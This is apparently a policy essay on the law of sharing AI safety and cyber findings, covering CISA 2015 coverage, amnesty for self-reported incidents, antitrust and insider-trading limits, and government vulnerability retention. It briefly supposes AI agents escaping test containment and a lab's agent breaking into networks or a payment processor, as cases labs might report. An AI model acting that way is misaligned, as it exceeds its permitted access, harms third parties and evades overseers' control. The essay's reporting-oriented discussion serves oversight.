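The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives the broadest American protection to people who share cyber information, but Congress keeps renewing it for only a few months at a time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that the law expired on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November, and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. Congress has since extended it to 11 December, which was still the expiry date given on 23 November in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

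The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the Act lapses, it will still protect information shared while it was in force. A lab with a borderline finding in early December therefore has a reason to send it before the deadline.

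Under the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, federal and state agencies must withhold qualifying information from the public. Firms don't lose trade-secret protection by sharing it with the federal government, and private firms can exchange it without breaking antitrust law. Officials can't use it to regulate a firm's lawful activities, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules.

All of this applies only to a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure". According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), an indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one, or the harm an incident caused. A defensive measure detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system. The table shows how these definitions would probably apply to labs' findings.

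| Finding | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a browser | Yes | The definition names security vulnerabilities |
| Criminals' use of a model to enter a bank | Mostly | Their methods and the harm count as indicators |
| Break-in by a lab's own agent | Mostly | The method and the harm count here too |
| Jailbreak | Uncertain | It defeats a safeguard, but perhaps not one that protects a computer system |
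| Test score for a model's hacking ability | Probably not | It describes no particular flaw or attack |
| Ability to design a virus | No | It doesn't threaten a computer system |

The Act may not cover a model's hacking score. It defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through a computer system, and a model that has attacked only a simulated network has not yet threatened anyone. A lawyer could still argue that the score is covered, because the definition of an indicator includes "any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat". CISA's fact sheet says that AI information is covered only if it meets the Act's definitions, and its guidance does not cover risks to life, health and property.

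A lab can partly get around this by splitting its report. A description of how the model defeated a particular login system would qualify, and the lab could send it through the Department of Homeland Security's official process, which also brings protection from lawsuits. The lab would send the statement that the model took control of six out of ten networks separately, under a contract. The security think tank CNAS (2026) wants information-sharing arrangements to include AI companies. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but MeriTalk mentions no provision that would extend the protections to capability findings.

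The Act's effect is hard to judge. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse (Alger, 2026, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*). But Global Finance reports that the government's automated exchange of threat information had 252 non-federal participants in 2020 and now has 87, even though the Act was in force for most of that time. Firms apparently want legal protection but also need something useful in return for sharing.

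### Penalties based on what a lab volunteers

A lab that reports its own mistake may give a regulator the evidence for a fine. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear penalties or lawsuits. For example, if a regulator would fine a lab $1 million for letting an agent escape from a test, but has only a 10% chance of discovering the escape itself, the lab's expected cost is $100,000 if it stays silent and $1 million if it reports.

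The regulator could change this by promising not to use the report to impose a fine. It could also add a fine for hiding the escape. With a 10% chance of being caught, an extra fine of more than $9 million would make silence cost more on average than reporting, since 10% of $10 million is $1 million. But that fine would be far above the $1 million maximum in California's law, and a lab might still hide the escape in the hope of not being caught.

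Aviation has used limited protection for decades. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty if they report within ten days and the violation was accidental. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It helps that NASA can't punish pilots. A bill introduced in November would set up something similar for cyber and AI incidents. It would create a review board inside CISA with no enforcement powers, and the board's reports would not assign liability (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

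Critics can fairly object that such protection shelters negligence. A lab could skip expensive containment, report each escape promptly and never pay a fine, while a more careful competitor pays for proper containment. The comparison with pilots is also limited, because a pilot who makes a serious mistake may die in the crash, which is a much stronger reason to be careful than anything a lab's executives face.

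The protection should therefore cover only the report. Officials could not use it as evidence for a fine, but they could still investigate the conduct using server logs, witnesses and other records. The lab should qualify only if it reported within days, warned anyone its agent had harmed, and preserved the evidence. It should lose the protection if it lied, acted recklessly or had the same failure twice. Victims should keep their right to sue.

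This would still leave arguments about where the other evidence came from, because investigators can use a report to work out where to look. Those arguments would be tedious, but they seem worth accepting in order to hear about escapes that nobody would otherwise discover.

### Exchanges between rival labs

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and exchanging business plans can be evidence of such an agreement. Safety findings are sometimes hard to separate from business plans. For example, a lab that tells its rivals its next model can hack into banks and won't launch before March has disclosed both a danger and its release schedule. If the rivals then all wait until April to release their own models, an antitrust lawyer might ask whether they agreed to delay.

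Researchers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that direct exchanges between labs could break it and concludes that labs need an intermediary. The Internet Governance Project (2026) calls the legal obstacles to sharing cyber information "a myth", because authorities have considered legitimate sharing lawful for over two decades. That is a good answer for information about software flaws and attackers' methods, but it is less reassuring for a lab that wants to discuss an unreleased model's biological capabilities or propose a joint delay.

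The Frontier Model Forum designed its March 2025 agreement partly to avoid antitrust trouble. It limits members to three categories of information, which they may use only for nine purposes:

- detecting threats
- making model development safer
- preparing for incidents
- evaluating models
- improving safeguards
- safety research
- writing safety policies
- monitoring for misuse
- finding weaknesses in their own systems

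The limits are sensible, but a lab can't make its engineers forget what they learn. If a rival reveals that its model became much better at hacking after a certain kind of training, the engineers who use this to improve their lab's safeguards may also build its next product. The Forum's brief mentions no audits and no penalty for misusing what a member has learned. It says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any.

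Members could reduce the problem by having the Forum's lawyers remove launch dates, prices and training details before passing a finding on. Each lab could also restrict the findings to safety staff who don't work on product plans. This would be difficult for small labs, where the same few people may do both jobs.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests using the 2015 Act's antitrust exemption as a model for AI. U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a similar exemption in the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). Their bill would let labs exchange information about AI systems that help make biological or cyber weapons, disrupt critical infrastructure or escape human control. It would therefore cover capability findings that the 2015 Act probably misses, but it would protect labs only from antitrust claims.

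A lab that received information under the bill would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. If sued, labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. This should discourage them from discussing prices at safety meetings.

The bill would also let labs agree to delay or limit a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restriction. This part needs more care because the bill's exemption for exchanging information expressly excludes boycotts and dividing up markets, but its exemption for agreements to delay has no such limit. Three large labs might agree to hold back a type of model that a smaller rival depends on. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop them if they failed to prove their good faith or if the delay would probably increase the overall danger. The House Rules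 Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta offered to the defence bill, contains a similar exemption.

### Trading on a warning

News of a serious flaw can move the share price of the company that made the product. Under American law, a person who agrees to keep information confidential and then secretly trades on it can be liable for insider trading. A signed confidentiality agreement therefore protects against insider trading as well as disclosure. A Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label on an unexpected email offers much weaker protection, because the recipient may not have agreed to keep the information confidential.

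The problem is more awkward for large banks, which may receive a lab's warnings while also using its models, lending it money and preparing to sell its shares to the public. For example, the lab might privately tell a bank's security team that one of the lab's own agents has broken into a payment processor.

| The bank's role | What the news might lead it to do |
|---|---|
| Recipient of the warning | Check its own connections to the processor and keep quiet |
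| Customer | Stop using the lab's agents, or ask for a discount |
| Lender | Reduce the lab's credit or charge more for it |
| Underwriter of the share sale | Make sure investors learn of a serious risk before they buy |

The security team should act on the first row and keep the news from the lending and trading desks. Banks already have information barriers for this purpose. But a bank that underwrites a share offering can be liable if the prospectus leaves out something important that it should have discovered. With the barrier in place, the bank could be selling shares while its security team knows about a problem that investors don't.

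The lab has to resolve this, because it has the main duty to make the prospectus accurate. It should tell the underwriters and their lawyers directly, and either describe the risk in the prospectus or postpone the sale. The security team can then keep its promise. The bank's compliance office should know that a warning exists, so that it can watch for suspicious trades. The office should watch quietly, because a sudden ban on trading one software company's shares would alert the whole trading floor to that company.

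Information barriers work poorly for top executives. The chief executives whom Bessent and Powell warned about Mythos in April are all responsible for security, lending and underwriting. They need to hear about a danger that requires a large budget to address, but they rarely need to know which product contains the flaw, so that detail can go to the head of security instead.

Selective-disclosure rules also complicate sharing. The American rule, Regulation FD, applies to companies with publicly registered securities, such as Google's parent and Microsoft. When senior officials of such a company give important unpublished information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who may trade on it, the company must publish it at the same time unless the recipients have expressly agreed to keep it confidential. A listed lab should therefore have confidentiality agreements with the largest banks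 before an emergency, because they would be hard to negotiate during an attack. A private lab is not covered until it registers its shares, but the rules against fraud and insider trading can still apply.

### Governments that keep a flaw secret

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. Under the charter published in 2017, it works as follows:

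1. An agency that has a newly discovered, unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. Other agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security as well as the NSA and CIA.
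4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year.

The board weighs how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack would do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence and how likely others are to find it. That likelihood should now be higher. A rival's AI scan may find a flaw next month that a spy agency could once have expected to keep to itself for years, so a yearly review looks too slow.

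Outsiders can't easily check whether the board strikes a fair balance. The government has said that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept. Under the charter, a confidentiality agreement with a private partner may also prevent disclosure. A lab that signs a strict confidentiality agreement with the NSA could therefore accidentally stop the agency from warning the software maker. The agreement should state that the maker is always an allowed recipient.

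The 2015 Act gives some protection by letting the government use information it receives under the Act only for listed purposes, such as protecting computer systems and responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm. Using a reported flaw to spy on a foreign ministry would ordinarily seem to fall outside that list. The Act also bars the president from making the Defense Department or the NSA an official entry point for these reports. But the reports can reach the Defense Department through Homeland Security, and a software maker would probably never learn that an agency had broken the limits on use, so the lab should still report the flaw directly to the maker.

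Giving an agency access to a model poses a bigger problem than giving it a single report, because the agency could use its test copy to look for new flaws in foreign systems. The government has not published the access terms under Executive Order 14409, but a lab should ask for a clause that allows only testing. Ropes & Gray says foreign developers may hesitate to submit models to an American spy agency.

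### The dispute between Anthropic and the US government

In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

The government was still fighting that case in April when Bessent and Powell warned bankers about Mythos. In June it imposed export controls on two of the company's newer models, then cleared one for selected American defenders. For much of the year, officials treated the company both as a security risk and as a source of warnings and defensive tools.

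If a lab says its model is unusually dangerous, officials would be negligent to ignore this when deciding who may use it. That could justify the export controls, but it doesn't explain the February order, which followed a dispute over contract terms. Whether or not that dispute influenced the later restrictions, other labs may worry that officials could use a safety warning as leverage in an unrelated negotiation.

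No confidentiality agreement can stop a government from using powers that Congress has given it, and a promise never to act on a finding would defeat the purpose of sending one. A narrower, more realistic promise would let officials restrict a model because of the danger the finding describes, but require them to give written reasons, say what would end the restriction, and keep the finding out of purchasing decisions and contract talks. Motives are difficult to prove, so a lab should keep a record of what it sent, to whom and when. If the law and its agreements allow, the lab can also send the finding to a second authority, such as Britain's testing institute, which would make it harder for one government to suppress or misrepresent the warning.

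### Model terms for one transfer

The terms below apply to an invented case. On 1 March 2027 a lab sends a bank supervisor a five-page summary showing that its model can break into company networks through a popular remote-access product. The product's maker expects to release a patch on 15 April.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To prepare banks for attacks through the named product. |
| Readers | Eight named officials. The supervisor logs every opening of the document. |
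| Permitted uses | Writing scenarios, questioning banks and ordering repairs. No cyberattacks, share trading or purchasing decisions, and no fine that relies on this document as evidence. |
| Onward sharing | Banks may receive the attached one-page warning. The lab must answer any request for wider sharing within 24 hours. If an attack is under way, the supervisor may share what is needed to stop it and tell the lab the same day. |
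| Retention | Encrypted storage, and no outside AI tools. The supervisor deletes the summary by 30 June 2027, except for records the law requires it to keep. |
| Breach notice | The supervisor tells the lab within 24 hours of suspecting a leak. It gives notice of any subpoena or records request before answering, if the law allows. |
| Feedback | By 31 March, the supervisor reports how many banks use the product and what was missing from the summary. It doesn't name the banks. |
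| Expiry | Confidentiality ends two weeks after the patch or on 30 June 2027, whichever comes first, unless both sides renew it in writing. |
| Outside review | A reviewer chosen and paid by both sides checks the log and publishes a short statement on whether each side kept the terms. |

The emergency exception to the limits on onward sharing deserves the most debate. Without it, a supervisor who saw criminals using the flaw on a Saturday night would have to wait for the lab's lawyers before sharing the finding. In agreeing to the exception, the lab accepts that someone else may decide to reveal part of its finding. The same-day notice gives the lab a chance to correct mistakes and tell the software maker what has been revealed.

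The lab may also want a later expiry date to avoid embarrassment, and the supervisor may want one to avoid questions about banks that were slow to install the patch. Both should resist this, because once most banks have installed it, secrecy mainly stops outsiders from learning what went wrong. If many banks still haven't installed the patch by the expiry date, the two sides can renew the agreement for another month.

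Some terms depend on the supervisor's legal powers. It may be unable to promise to ignore evidence of an offence, and it can't contract out of a public-records law. Its lawyers should identify these limits before the lab sends anything. Ideally the two sides would sign a standing agreement in advance, so that when a finding arrives they need to fill in only the product, the readers and the dates.
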